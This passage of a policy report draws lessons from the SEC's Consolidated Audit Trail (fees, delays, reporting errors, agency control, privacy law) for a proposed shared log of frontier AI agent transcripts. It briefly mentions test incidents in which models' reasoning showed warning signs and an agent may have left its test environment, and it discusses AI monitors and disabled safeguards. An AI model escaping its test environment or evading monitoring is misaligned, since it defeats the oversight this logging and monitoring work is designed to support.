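Citadel Securities asked the SEC to restrict the use of the reserve, which broker-dealers had helped fund. The SEC declined to make an immediate rule and later said that the SROs could lawfully spend the money. The reserve served its purpose by keeping the CAT running for about six months without new bills to broker-dealers. But it held $155.4 million at the start of 2026, more than the whole revised budget for the year, so Citadel Securities had reason to ask why the company had collected so much.

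In March 2026 the SEC approved a new version of the formula. It kept the division into thirds, updated the economic analysis, and barred the SROs from creating a new fee to pass their share directly to broker-dealers. The formula expires on March 31, 2028.

Despite the ban on direct fees, an SRO can still ask the SEC to approve an increase in its other fees. The SEC estimates that broker-dealers would bear 79% of the total if FINRA alone recovered its share this way, and all of it if every SRO did. FINRA has promised not to create a CAT recovery fee while the formula lasts. For the exchanges, the ban will restrain costs only if the SEC strictly examines increases in their other fees.

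Eight days after the new order, the American Securities Association and Citadel Securities took the SEC back to the same court. In *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, Berry and Coleman (2026) argue on behalf of the libertarian think tank that the order is unlawful because Congress never clearly authorised such a large and intrusive system. The case was still pending when they filed the brief on May 28, and there appears to have been no ruling since. A separate class action in Texas challenges the CAT as a whole. In February a judge put that case on hold until July 2026 while the SEC reviewed the system. Legis1 notes that the SEC's November proposal would replace the disputed fees with money from Congress.

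An AI log would be less exposed to these disputes if a statute created it, specified who must pay and set the payment formula. Berry and Coleman's constitutional objections to mass collection would remain, and they are likely to be stronger against a store of private conversations than against one of stock orders.

### The fee on one trade

The current fee took effect in May 2026. The SEC's notice sets out the calculation, which the SROs based on expected costs from May to December.

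1. CAT LLC budgeted $94.0 million for those eight months and added a quarter, $23.5 million, for its reserve. That made $117.5 million.
2. It used $102.4 million of the existing reserve, which left $15.1 million to raise.
3. It divided the $15.1 million by the roughly 4 trillion shares it expected to change hands. An options contract normally counts as 100 shares.
4. It divided the result by three and rounded it to $0.000001 per share.

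If a customer buys 500 shares, the buyer's and seller's brokers each owe a twentieth of a cent. For 10 options contracts, each broker would owe a tenth of a cent.

The fee is low only because the reserve covers most of the cost. Without the reserve, each broker would pay about half a cent for the 500 shares under the same calculation. Only about $23.5 million of the reserve should remain by the end of 2026, so the next fee will probably have to be much higher. The current rate continues until the SROs introduce a new fee, according to FINRA CAT's *CAT Fee Alert 2026-1* (2026).

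Investors are likely to bear most of this cost, because broker-dealers can pass it on. About 38.6 million distinct customer codes appeared in trades in the last quarter of 2025. If broker-dealers bore the whole 2026 cost and passed it on evenly, each customer would pay about $4 a year. In practice, the people and firms that trade most would pay far more than the rest.

With a per-share fee, investing the same amount costs more when the share price is lower. Someone who spends $1,000 on 50-cent shares buys 2,000 of them and incurs 400 times the fee of someone who spends the same on $200 shares and buys five. Citadel Securities says that stocks priced below a dollar make up a third of retail trading in listed shares, which puts a disproportionate amount of the cost on small investors.

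Under the formula, firms also pay nothing for quotes and cancelled orders, which make up most of the database. A firm that posts 10,000 quotes and completes one trade pays only for the trade. Firms therefore have little reason to send fewer messages, so the SEC has asked whether fees should reflect the burden each firm puts on the system. But the present formula has a large advantage for oversight because a firm can't lower its bill by failing to report a cancelled order.

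### Four ways to charge for an AI log

The same choice would arise if frontier developers shared a log. Suppose, for illustration, that the log costs $100 million a year and covers three developers. Developer A runs a popular chatbot and accounts for 70% of public usage and 45% of computing. Developer B uses its models mostly for its own research and accounts for 25% of public usage and 50% of computing. Developer C is a newcomer with 5% of each.

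| Basis of the charge | A pays | B pays | C pays | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fee per developer | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | Investors and customers, with the heaviest burden on small developers |
| Usage | $70 million | $25 million | $5 million | Paying customers |
| Computing | $45 million | $50 million | $5 million | Customers and investors |
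| General taxation | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Nothing directly | Taxpayers, including people who don't use AI |

An equal fee is the simplest to collect and gives developers no reason to log less, but it is the hardest on newcomers. A developer at the lower spending threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act, $1 billion over three years, would pay about 10% of its average annual spending on AI, while one at the higher threshold of $10 billion would pay 1%. Small developers would have a reason to stay below the size that triggers the fee, or to sell themselves to a larger rival.

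A usage charge scales with the size of each developer's business and could cost very little per person. Spread over a billion users, $100 million a year is 10 cents each, although developers would have to recover it from the minority of users who pay. A flat charge per token would raise the price of a cheap model by a larger percentage than the price of an expensive one, which is the same problem the CAT has with cheap shares.

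A usage charge should depend on the text a model processes, whether or not the developer logs it. If developers paid for every record they submitted, they could save money by recording less. A charge on public usage would still miss the internal tests whose transcripts are most important for an outside log to hold. Under that charge, Developer B would pay only a quarter of the cost while doing half the computing, much of it on unreleased models.

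A fee based on computing use would cover training, research and internal tests as well as public use. Cloud providers' bills would give an independent count of the computing that developers rent. The fee would reward more efficient models, but it would also make safety tests slightly more expensive and give developers a reason to under-report the computing in their own data centres. A discount for safety tests would reduce the added expense, but developers could then also misreport ordinary work as testing. Inspectors would have to verify the figures with or without the discount.

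Taxation spreads the cost across the public, who would benefit from fewer accidents. Developers could not cut off the log's funding by withholding payment, and none would gain by hiding usage or computing. But the log would have to compete with other public spending for money every year, and the companies creating the risk would contribute nothing extra. A government can combine taxation with a levy. The SEC collects transaction fees from the SROs to recover the cost of its annual budget, and investors largely bear the cost of those fees.

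A charge on computing seems the best way to fund a log of internal test transcripts, because the developers that do the most work out of public view would pay the most. A small flat fee could cover a registry of deployment records, which costs little to keep and holds much the same information for every developer. The operator could also charge extra for late or defective records, an idea the SEC has raised for the CAT. A developer whose transcripts arrived without times, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face attack, would then pay for reconstructing the times.

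Whatever the basis for dividing the cost, developers should not set the total, because they could weaken oversight by cutting the budget. A regulator could set it after hearing their objections, and a fixed formula could determine each payer's share.

### How much more it costs to keep whole transcripts

A summary of an agent's run might record the time, the model version, the tools used and the outcome in two kilobytes. The full text of the run takes more space, and how much more depends on how the developer saves it.

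Agents usually work by calling a model repeatedly, and each call sends the model the whole history of the task so far. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the finished transcript contains 100,000 tokens. But a log that saves the full input and output of every call stores the first 1,000 tokens 100 times, the next 1,000 tokens 99 times, and so on, for a total of 5.05 million tokens, about 50 times as much. Doubling the number of steps doubles the size of the transcript but roughly quadruples the size of this log.

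The next table assumes 10 million such runs a day, four bytes per token and a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month. The figures are illustrative and leave out backups, security and the computing needed to search the archive.

| What the log keeps | Size of one run | New data per year | Annual cost of storing one year's runs | Annual cost of storing five years' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2 kilobytes | 7.3 terabytes | About $1,800 | About $8,800 |
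| Transcript, with each passage saved once | 0.4 megabytes | 1,460 terabytes | About $350,000 | About $1.8 million |
| Every model call in full | 20.2 megabytes | 73,700 terabytes | About $17.7 million | About $88 million |

Under these assumptions, a transcript takes up 200 times as much space as a summary but is still cheap to store. Removing repeated text cuts the storage bill by 98% and preserves everything the agent saw or did, provided the log records which passages went into each call. That is a much better way to save money than deleting data after three years, as the CAT does. But some runs would be far larger than the example, as many of the Hugging Face transcripts were, and images or video would take even more space.

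Reading transcripts would cost more than storing them. A first pass by an AI monitor at one cent per run would cost $36.5 million a year. Examining just 100 runs a day as closely as the outside investigators examined the Hugging Face transcripts would cost about $300 per run, adding $11 million a year. An operator short of money could therefore save far more by cutting back on reading than by deleting transcripts, and outsiders would take longer to notice. A funding law should set aside a minimum amount for reading, separate from the storage budget.

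## Delays and data quality in a shared log

A shared log is useful only once it is built and its entries are accurate. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took twelve years to go from rule to finished system, and three broker-dealers alone have sent it more than 100 billion late or inaccurate reports.

### From the flash crash to a finished system

The SEC adopted Rule 613 in July 2012, more than two years after the flash crash. The self-regulatory organisations (SROs) then finished every major step late.

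| Step | Original deadline | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SROs file a joint plan | April 2013 | September 2014 | 17 months |
| Exchanges and FINRA start reporting | November 2017 | November 2018 | 12 months |
| Large broker-dealers start reporting | November 2018 | June 2020 | 19 months |
| Last small broker-dealers start reporting | November 2019 | December 2021 | 25 months |
| SROs declare the system complete | December 2022 | July 2024 | 19 months |

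The reporting deadlines ran from the SEC's approval of the SROs' plan in November 2016, when more than a third of the twelve years had already passed. The SROs, which compete with one another, needed two extensions to agree on a plan. The SEC then took another two years to review it, while the SROs revised it.

The choice of contractor caused the next delay. In January 2017 the SROs picked Thesys, a financial technology company, over bidders that included FINRA. The exchanges began reporting to Thesys a year late, and broker-dealers never reported to it at all. Early in 2019 the SROs replaced Thesys with FINRA, whose subsidiary, FINRA CAT, had the first broker-dealers reporting about 16 months later. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2019, the committee's chair recalled asking the SEC in 2012 to consider building on FINRA's Order Audit Trail System (OATS). That looks like good advice now, since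 FINRA already collected order reports from many of the same firms. FINRA CAT also had an easier start because the SEC let it phase in broker-dealers' reports in five stages.

Disputes over personal data held up the rest. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, critics called at the last minute for the CAT to be postponed because they feared that hackers would steal customers' details. In 2020 the SEC let the SROs stop collecting social security numbers, so they had to design a substitute. The broker-dealer now converts the number into an interim code, and a separate part of the CAT converts that into the customer's final code. The SROs did not report the customer database complete until July 2024, and seven months later the SEC began dropping the requirement to supply names and addresses. Firms and SROs had spent years building something that regulators used for only months. Legislators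 could avoid this with an AI log by deciding which personal data it may hold before anyone starts building it.

In September 2019 the SEC proposed its financial penalties for late delivery, tied to four dated milestones. By December 2020 the SROs were asking the SEC for four more months to deliver an error-correction function due at the end of that year. The penalties may have prevented longer delays, but the final milestone was still delayed by a year and a half.

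The format also kept changing after completion. The SROs published version 4.2.0 of the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) in June 2026, six years after broker-dealers began reporting. When a new version changes a field, firms have to update their software, which can introduce new errors.

### How reports go wrong

For an order placed on a Monday, FINRA CAT tells firms by noon on Tuesday which reports failed its checks. Firms must correct them by 8 a.m. on Thursday. Regulators can see the raw reports from Wednesday morning, but they don't get the corrected and linked version until the following Tuesday.

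The simplest faults are wrong or empty fields, and the number of faulty records is a poor guide to how much harm they do. FX News Group's *Citadel Securities to pay $1M fine for alleged FINRA rule violations* lists 33 types of error that the trading firm made between June 2020 and July 2022, affecting about 42.2 billion events. In 31.2 billion of them, the firm failed to enter "0" for the number of shares still wanted after a customer or trader had cancelled the whole order. An analyst could have filled in that zero. In 4.3 billion events, the firm left out the code for "immediate or cancel", an instruction to trade at once and cancel whatever remains. This was more misleading, because without the code an automatic cancellation could look like a trader withdrawing an order on purpose, which is one of the signs of spoofing.

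Clock differences cause subtler faults. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official US time, according to WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say*. Broker-dealers are allowed 50 milliseconds, 500 times as long. Markets Media's *Time Stamp, Data Usage Central in CAT Debate* (2016) reported that this tolerance dominated discussion when the SEC presented the plan.

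Suppose Broker A's clock runs 40 milliseconds fast and Broker B's runs 40 milliseconds slow, both within the limit. Broker A sends Broker B an order at 10:00:00.000, and it arrives 30 milliseconds later. Broker A records 10:00:00.040 and Broker B records 09:59:59.990, so the order seems to have arrived 50 milliseconds before it left.

Software can also record the wrong time even when the clock is right. FindKnowDo's *NYSE Texas Fines Firm for CAT Trade Reporting Failures* describes a firm whose code put a zero in the tenths-of-a-second place in about 14.8 billion events. That could make an event appear up to nine-tenths of a second early, long enough for an automated trader to place and cancel many orders.

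A chain of reports breaks when FINRA CAT's software cannot find a report's "parent", the earlier event that led to it. The usual cause is a missing report, but the CAT NMS Plan's *Known Issues List* (2020) shows that the central system could break chains too. The software failed to link some option orders to their parents when a corporate action, such as a merger, changed the option's symbol. On a day when the market closed early, it did not recognise the early close and wrongly marked some afternoon events as unlinked.

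Some links are missing because firms never recorded them. A broker-dealer often combines several customers' orders into one larger order, and its software for taking orders may not be connected to its software for executing them. In January 2026 the SEC excused firms from linking such orders until 2028. It also accepts that a foreign customer who shows different identity documents to different brokers may receive several customer codes, which would make one trader look like several people to regulators.

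### What the error rates measure

Rule 613 defines the CAT's error rate as the percentage of collected events whose reported data does not fully and accurately reflect what happened in the market. The SROs' plan set an initial maximum of 5%. At that rate, 7.7 trillion of the 154 trillion events in 2024 could have had faulty data.

Nobody can measure a log's accuracy directly, because that would require knowing what really happened in every case. FINRA CAT instead counts the errors it can detect. The CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Compliance Report Card Glossary January 2021* (2021) defines a firm's monthly compliance error rate as its errors divided by the number of its records the system processed.

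A firm can score well on that measure while sending poor data. Suppose it should report 1,000 events but sends only 900, and the software finds errors in nine of them. The error rate is 1%, although 109 of the firm's events are missing or wrong. The CAT also counts the reports it could not link, which catches some omissions because another firm's report of the same event has no match. It does not catch an omitted event that no other firm reported.

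The limited published results look good. In June 2020, WatersTechnology's *As June Deadline Looms, Broker-Dealers Begin Reporting to the CAT* reported that error rates were well below what was expected. When the SROs declared the system complete in July 2024, they were also vouching that it met the initial maximum error rate, because the SEC had made that part of the definition of completion. But in April 2026, about six years after broker-dealers began reporting, the SEC was still asking the public whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate and how to calculate one.

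Averages also hide firms that report badly. Instinet, a broker-dealer, reported about 17% of its events late between June and November 2020, and about 8% late over the next two years, according to Katten's *FINRA Settles First Significant CAT Reporting Enforcement Action*.

More seriously, a report can pass every automated check and still be false. For a long time, the firm that NYSE Texas fined did not compare the reports that the CAT had accepted with its own trading records. When it began doing so, its staff compared three reports a quarter. If 1% of its reports had been wrong, a sample of three would have had about a 3% chance of including a wrong one. The firm later switched to automated daily comparisons, which it could have used from the start.

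### Penalties for bad reports

ThinkAdvisor (2026) found that FINRA brought 35 cases over trade reporting in 2025, with fines totalling about $5.9 million. The largest was against Goldman Sachs, which had misreported 36.6 billion events over three years, according to FX News Group's *FINRA censures, fines Goldman Sachs for alleged rule violations*. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs fined for failing to properly report billions of trades* (2025) attributes the errors to faulty code. The fine also covered a separate failure in 2021.

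| Firm | Faulty events | Period | Fine | Fine per million events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instinet | At least 31.2 billion late, and billions inaccurate | June 2020 to December 2022 | $3.8 million | At most $122 |
| Citadel Securities | About 46 billion inaccurate or late | June 2020 to June 2024 | $1 million | About $22 |
| Goldman Sachs | 36.6 billion inaccurate | June 2020 to June 2023 | $1.45 million | At most $40 |
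| Firm fined by NYSE Texas | 14.8 billion with wrong times, 16.2 billion missing | Nearly two years for the missing events | $200,000 | About $6 |

According to FINRA (2023), Instinet hired an outside company to send its reports but had no adequate description of its own order data, so the contractor could not translate the data into the CAT's format. Instinet knew about this problem before reporting began and warned FINRA to expect trouble, but it did not check the accuracy of its reports until the third quarter of 2021. It eventually identified about 180 types of error. The contractor's system was also too small for the volume of data. When Instinet settled in August 2023, it still had not fixed every known fault.

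Citadel Securities did better at finding its own mistakes, catching many in internal reviews, but some lasted nearly two years. After fixing the cause of each mistake, the firm took between one and 17 months to send the missing or corrected reports. An investigator who searched the CAT in the meantime would have unknowingly relied on incomplete or incorrect data.

These fines are small for firms of this size. Instinet's settlement also required it to hire an independent consultant to review its reporting, which probably did more good than the fine. A regulator of AI logs could base penalties on how long a fault lasts after the developer should have noticed it, and reduce them for developers that find and report their own errors. A fine for each faulty entry would punish the empty "0" field far more heavily than a single missing transcript.

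### Why the blue sheets outlasted OATS

The SEC expected firms to report to old and new systems in parallel for less than two and a half years. Parallel reporting to OATS and the CAT lasted only about 14 months, until September 2021, because the two systems recorded much the same information.

The electronic blue sheets are harder to replace. They identify customers, cover bonds, and can go back further than the three years of data the CAT must now keep. When the SEC approved the CAT plan in 2016, it told its staff to propose within six months how to remove the overlap between the two systems. But staff could not judge whether the CAT was an adequate substitute until its customer database was finished, and the SEC then removed the data the CAT needed to replace the blue sheets.

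The two systems are also hard to use together. The CAT labels each trading account with a code chosen by the broker-dealer, but the blue-sheet form has no field for that code, so an investigator who finds a suspicious account in the CAT has to ask the broker-dealer about it manually. The Financial Information Forum, whose participants include broker-dealers and exchanges, has suggested a new system in which regulators would send the account codes and firms would return the customers' details. In March 2026, FINRA was considering how to build such a system.

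Until then, firms must maintain software and staff for both systems and answer the roughly 200,000 letters that blue-sheet requests generate a year. They can also make mistakes in both. The National Law Review describes faults in Goldman Sachs's blue-sheet reporting that lasted from November 2012 to October 2022 and overlapped with its CAT errors for more than two years.

Frontier developers would face similar duplication. One incident could require separate reports to California and New York, on different deadlines, and then an entry in the shared log. A law creating the log should name the reports the log will replace and how accurate it must be before it replaces them.

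### The same faults in an AI log

Developers that reported in their own formats would probably repeat most of the CAT's errors. One might mark a run "completed" when the agent stops, and another only when the agent has done what the user asked, so a combined count of completed runs would be meaningless. Empty fields would be worse than they were for Citadel Securities, because a blank human-approval field could mean that nobody approved the action, that it needed no approval, or that the software failed to record the approval.

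Settings that apply to many requests at once would be easy to miss. In the securities markets, a firm can set up its connection to an exchange so that the same instruction applies to every order sent through it. The instruction often isn't in the order message, so the sender may have no record of it for a particular order. In January 2026 the SEC stopped requiring senders to report these settings but kept the requirement for recipients, who apply them. An AI developer may likewise switch off a safeguard for one customer or one series of tests, and the individual requests would not show this. The developer running the model should have to record the setting with each run.

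Links between records would also break, much as they did for option orders when their symbol changed. If an agent restarted under a new identifier, the log would no longer link it to the subagents it launched earlier.

The CAT also offers evidence on where to collect log entries. FINRA CAT has to use computing power to put reports into a consistent form, and SEC staff have found that this causes trouble when they process and interpret the data. In 2023 two industry groups, including SIFMA, argued that firms should have derived their reports from FIX, the standard format in which they already send orders, instead of from the internal systems that process orders afterwards. The equivalent for AI would be to take entries from the messages that pass between the model, its tools and other companies. A developer that tried to reconstruct the entries later from its dashboards could end up, like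 Instinet, with logs that few of its own staff understand. The draft AI log formats don't yet settle these questions.

### A shared identifier and clock rule

A workable identifier rule would need to cover at least five things.

1. Each run has its own identifier, which begins with a code for the company. The company never reuses it, and keeps it if the run restarts.
2. The entry for each run includes the identifier of the run that launched it. If a person launched it, the entry contains an explicit code for that instead of a blank.
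3. When one company's agent passes work to another company, it includes a handover label in the message, and both companies report the label.
4. A repeated attempt keeps the label of the original request and adds an attempt number, so that three tries at one payment don't look like three payments.
5. A correction refers to the faulty entry and leaves it in place. If developers could overwrite entries, as a careless design might allow, they could pass off tampering as a correction.

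The clock rule can be looser than the one for exchanges. Many agent steps take a second or more, so a tolerance of 50 milliseconds would usually put two companies' steps in the right order. Within one machine, a counter can show the sequence without a clock. The rule should also require a single time zone and specify which moment to record. If an agent sends a request at noon and the logging software writes it down a minute later, an investigator needs to know which time is in the entry.

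### Twelve years and 110 days

If a major model comes out about every 110 days, about 40 would come out during a build as long as the CAT's. Even in the securities markets, the median number of options quotes per day grew almost 28-fold while the SROs worked on the CAT, from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. In AI, a reporting fault that went undetected for two years, like the longest at Citadel Securities, would affect the records of six or seven major models.

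A log for frontier developers would probably take less than the CAT's full twelve years, because it could start with about five firms, whereas more than 1,200 were ready to report to the CAT when its first broker-dealer phase began. FINRA CAT took 16 months from its appointment to the first broker-dealer reports. That is a better estimate for a narrow system with an experienced operator, though it is still long enough for four or five major model releases. Developers and regulators would also have to agree on a plan first, which took the SROs and the SEC more than four years.

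The obvious way to save time is to begin with a few compulsory fields that should stay useful as models change.

| Field | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the run and its parent | Which runs belonged to the same task |
| Start and end times | What happened first |
| Model version | Which model to rerun |
| Purpose, such as customer use or a safety test | Whether other records are likely to exist |
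| Safeguard settings | Whether the developer had switched off any protection |
| Human approval, or a code for "none" | Who was responsible |
| Outside addresses contacted | Whether an agent left its test environment |
| Hash and location of the transcript | Where the full record is, and whether anyone has changed it |

The objection is that a log this small would leave out the most important evidence. In Anthropic's test incidents, the clearest warnings were in the models' written reasoning, which none of these fields would have contained. The list of outside addresses might have revealed the open internet connection, but such a field is easy to include in hindsight, and the next failure may leave evidence only in data that the log does not require.

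This is a strong objection to using the small log alone. It is much weaker if developers must also keep the full transcripts, because the log then serves as an index. It would show an investigator that a run took place, which model was involved and where to find the transcript. Waiting for a format that captured everything would leave investigators without an index for several more years, and the format would probably be out of date by the time it was ready.

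A small first version could also become permanent, since developers would have little reason to volunteer for more. The SEC faced this problem when the SROs asked to permanently exclude from the CAT some orders and quotes that traders announce aloud on exchange floors. The SEC decided that the SROs had not justified a permanent exception and allowed one only until July 31, 2030. An AI regulator could likewise set a date for each omitted field to become compulsory unless developers can show why it shouldn't.

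## Whether a public agency should hold the records

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) away from the exchanges and FINRA, which it had ordered to build the system fourteen years earlier. Its reasons, mostly about money and management, are arguments against having a consortium run a shared log, but they don't show whether a government should hold records as private as people's conversations with an AI.

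### The SEC's plan

The Federal Register published the SEC's proposal, *Restructuring the Governance and Funding Model of the Consolidated Audit Trail* (File No. S7-2026-40), on November 24. According to *SEC moves to reshape Consolidated Audit Trail funding and oversight* (Umesh, 2026), the SEC would withdraw Rule 613, which requires the self-regulatory organisations (SROs) to run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and replace it with a new Rule 17a-26. Exchanges, FINRA and broker-dealers would report substantially the same information as they do now, but to the SEC or a body it designates. Congress would appropriate the funding.

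Broker-dealers currently report to the CAT because the SROs' rules require it. Under the proposal, they would have to report directly to the SEC. A takeover would therefore move the CAT closer to the older electronic blue sheets system, in which the SEC itself demands records from firms under Rule 17a-25.

Day-to-day reporting might hardly change if the SEC took over the CAT. In August, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins asked staff to draft a rule that would keep the CAT's existing infrastructure and reporting specifications, according to the letter reproduced in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (Atkins, 2026). SIFMA, the broker-dealers' trade association, has suggested that FINRA CAT could run the system, Legis1 reports. FINRA CAT might then keep operating the same computers, but for the SEC instead of the Operating Committee.

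The SEC would also have to write rules on details that the SROs' plan now covers. According to Legis1, the proposal would set a 50-millisecond tolerance for most clocks, as the plan does for broker-dealers. It would also require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and keep the results for at least three years.

Atkins expected the transition to last until late 2027. The SEC has not said when it will adopt a final rule.

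According to Umesh, the SEC argues that the decentralised structure has made the CAT harder to administer, and Atkins points to "cost overruns, funding, and governance". Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, says the plan would cut more than $100 million in annual costs. But Umesh attributes a saving of that size to exemptions and amendments the SEC had already approved. The SROs were still running the system when those savings were made, so the savings are not evidence that an agency would run it more cheaply.

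### Who wants the SEC in charge

Hundreds of people and organisations commented on the SEC's concept release in April. Atkins found one theme was that investors and market participants wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding the CAT. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) confirms SIFMA's support for the November proposal, but the proposal's supporters want different things from it.

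| Group | What it has asked for | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| SIFMA | SEC control, funding through Congress and a broader advisory committee | An end to CAT fees for its members |
| Nasdaq and Cboe | Funding through Congress and equal access to the data for every SRO | Relief from their share of the cost, while keeping the data |
| FINRA | Funding through Congress | Relief from its share, and possibly a continuing contract for its subsidiary |
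| American Securities Association | Less collection of investors' data and an end to customer codes | Lower fees and less tracking of its members' clients |
| Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for financial reform | SEC control with secure funding, and no weaker reporting requirements | No obvious financial benefit |

Some of this support predates the current dispute over fees. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, argued in *Making the Case for Congressional Oversight Over CAT Funding* (2023) that the CAT amounted to an extra tax on trading shares and options, and that Congress should oversee it. FINRA (2026) called the CAT's role in market oversight essential but supported looking for further savings.

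The American Securities Association's support is harder to explain. According to Randall, its chief executive welcomed the proposal and called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless government surveillance. Yet the proposal would give the government ownership of the CAT. SEC staff can already search it, so the transfer would not change who in the government can read the records.

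Regulators have read broker-dealers' records for decades, and the argument over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is about who manages a database they already use. By contrast, no agency now has a standing collection of chatbot conversations. Giving an agency one would create a new power, and support for public operation from firms that want to stop paying for the CAT is little evidence of whether that would be wise.

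### Money that Congress votes each year

The main doubts about the takeover concern its funding. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026) relays a statement from Better Markets, which has long wanted the SEC to run the CAT but wants it to secure funding before it completes the takeover. The group points out that, by the SEC's own account, uncertainty over appropriations could disrupt the CAT's funding, and the CAT may have to compete with the agency's other programmes for money if Congress provides too little.

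The CAT's revised 2026 budget of $147 million is about 7% of the SEC's recent annual budget of roughly $2.1 billion. If Congress transferred the system to the SEC without adding money, the SEC would have to cut either the CAT or its spending on examiners, lawyers and economists.

User fees, rather than taxpayers, would cover the cost, but Congress would still have to approve the spending each year. In October and November 2025, much of the US government closed for 43 days because Congress had not approved its funding. The SEC sent most of its staff home, although its public filing system kept running. A log could probably keep receiving records during a similar closure with few people present, but the people who read its alerts would be at home while developers' agents kept working.

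An AI agency would also struggle to pay for reading enough transcripts in a normal year. Under the cost assumptions used earlier for 10 million agent runs a day, this would cost about $47.5 million a year, almost half of the roughly $100 million a year that a draft House bill implied for the government's entire AI testing centre. The agency would still need scarce engineers to secure the records.

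Hiring a contractor would ease the shortage of engineers, as it might for the SEC, but an agency still needs enough expertise of its own to know when the contractor is wrong. Atkins asked staff to assess what resources the SEC would need to take responsibility for the CAT, which is a sensible step before a transfer.

Congress can avoid yearly votes on an agency's budget by giving the agency a permanent source of income. It did this for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But elected representatives then lose their simplest way to restrain an agency that misuses its powers. Steady funding would probably be worth that loss for a body that only inspected developers' safety tests, but it is much less attractive for one that stored the public's conversations.

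### How customers' names left the CAT

The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would have stored every investor's identity in one database. The SEC's concept release describes how the agency backed away from that idea.

| Date | What the SEC allowed the CAT to drop |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' social security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the US |
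| January 2026 | The same details for foreign individuals, and names and addresses for companies and authorised traders; employer identification numbers; customer data already in the system |

FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, publicly urged the second step a few weeks before the SEC took it. A FINRA subsidiary runs the database, so his request to hold less data makes it hard to dismiss the privacy concern as a tactic of firms trying to avoid oversight.

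The record still includes coded customer identifiers, which regulators need to catch someone who spreads a manipulation among several brokers. The codes don't make customers anonymous, because someone who knew the time and size of two of a colleague's trades could look for the one code attached to both and then see all the colleague's other trades. The American Securities Association wants the SEC to abolish the codes as well. That would remove this danger, but also much of the reason for having a consolidated record.

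Customers' personal data is still at risk after names were removed from the CAT, because regulators still use blue sheets to identify customers. The Financial Information Forum told the SEC that one blue-sheet response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. The Forum said it knew of no rule requiring regulators to encrypt the numbers in storage. Firms usually have ten business days to answer a request, and each response gives the regulator another copy of the data.

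Leaving identities with firms is still safer than collecting everyone's in advance. But an AI regulator that requested them from firms as needed would gradually build up its own collection unless the law required it to delete each answer when the inquiry ended.

### Davidson v. Atkins and the Fourth Amendment

In 2024 a group of investors challenged the CAT in a federal court in Texas, in a class action now called *Davidson v. Atkins*. They dispute the SEC's authority to make the SROs run the system. They also argue that collecting records of every investor's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court had not ruled on either claim by February 2026, when it extended a pause in the case until July 15 at the SEC's request.

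The investors must overcome a long-standing doctrine that people lose most Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. Courts have applied it to bank records, and investors give stock orders to brokers in much the same way. The investors' best reply is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a phone's location records from the phone company. The Court reasoned that such records give an intimate picture of a person's life and so remain protected even though a company holds them.

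The SEC has weakened the case against the CAT by removing customers' names from it. If the SEC took over the CAT with money from Congress, that would help answer the complaint that it built the system without Congress's support, though funding a database is not the same as authorising it by law. But the SEC could no longer defend the CAT by saying that a private consortium collects the data.

A government store of AI conversations would be easier to challenge in court than the CAT. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of a customer's messages. A government lawyer could argue that the ruling doesn't cover chatbots, because a chatbot's developer receives the message rather than just carrying it. But what people write to a chatbot is much closer to an email than to a stock order,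 and a law that sent every conversation to an agency would invite an immediate challenge.

### Bulk downloads and the SEC's data lapse

Security depends on how many people can open a database and what they can take out of it. The CAT must support at least 3,000 users at once, including SEC and SRO staff, FINRA CAT employees and outside contractors. SIFMA understands that regulators can download large data sets into their own systems, and objects that each copy gives hackers another target.

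It calls for the SEC to return to an idea from the agency's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* (2020), a secure workspace in which regulators would analyse the data without taking it away. This would reduce the number of copies, although regulators would find it harder to combine CAT data with their own, and a failure in the workspace could stop everyone's investigations at once. Such a workspace seems worth these drawbacks for AI transcripts, because a copied conversation may embarrass someone for the rest of their life, whereas trading data soon loses much of its commercial value.

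SIFMA also complains that outsiders have never been able to assess the CAT's security because nobody has disclosed how it works. Secrecy about particular defences is reasonable, but an agency could still let cleared outside specialists test them, much as METR's employee tested Anthropic's monitoring, and report to Congress.

Agency staff, as well as outside attackers, can expose records. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026) reports an investigation by the SEC's inspector general into an employee who has since retired. She opened enforcement files from home without permission or any need to see them, and let her adult son read them while she left the room. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025 and later sent other users more pictures of her work laptop. She had also opened a related case that she had no authority to view. Prosecutors declined to charge either of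 them.

The files were in the SEC's case management system, not the CAT, so the episode does not show that anyone can break into the CAT. The American Securities Association nevertheless cited it as proof of a wider weakness in the SEC's systems. The episode is fair evidence of a specific weakness, which is that an employee could open files they had no work to do on. Encryption and strong passwords do little against an employee who logs in normally, so an agency holding AI records would need to grant access case by case and have someone outside the investigating team check who had opened which files.

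### Why conversations reveal more than orders

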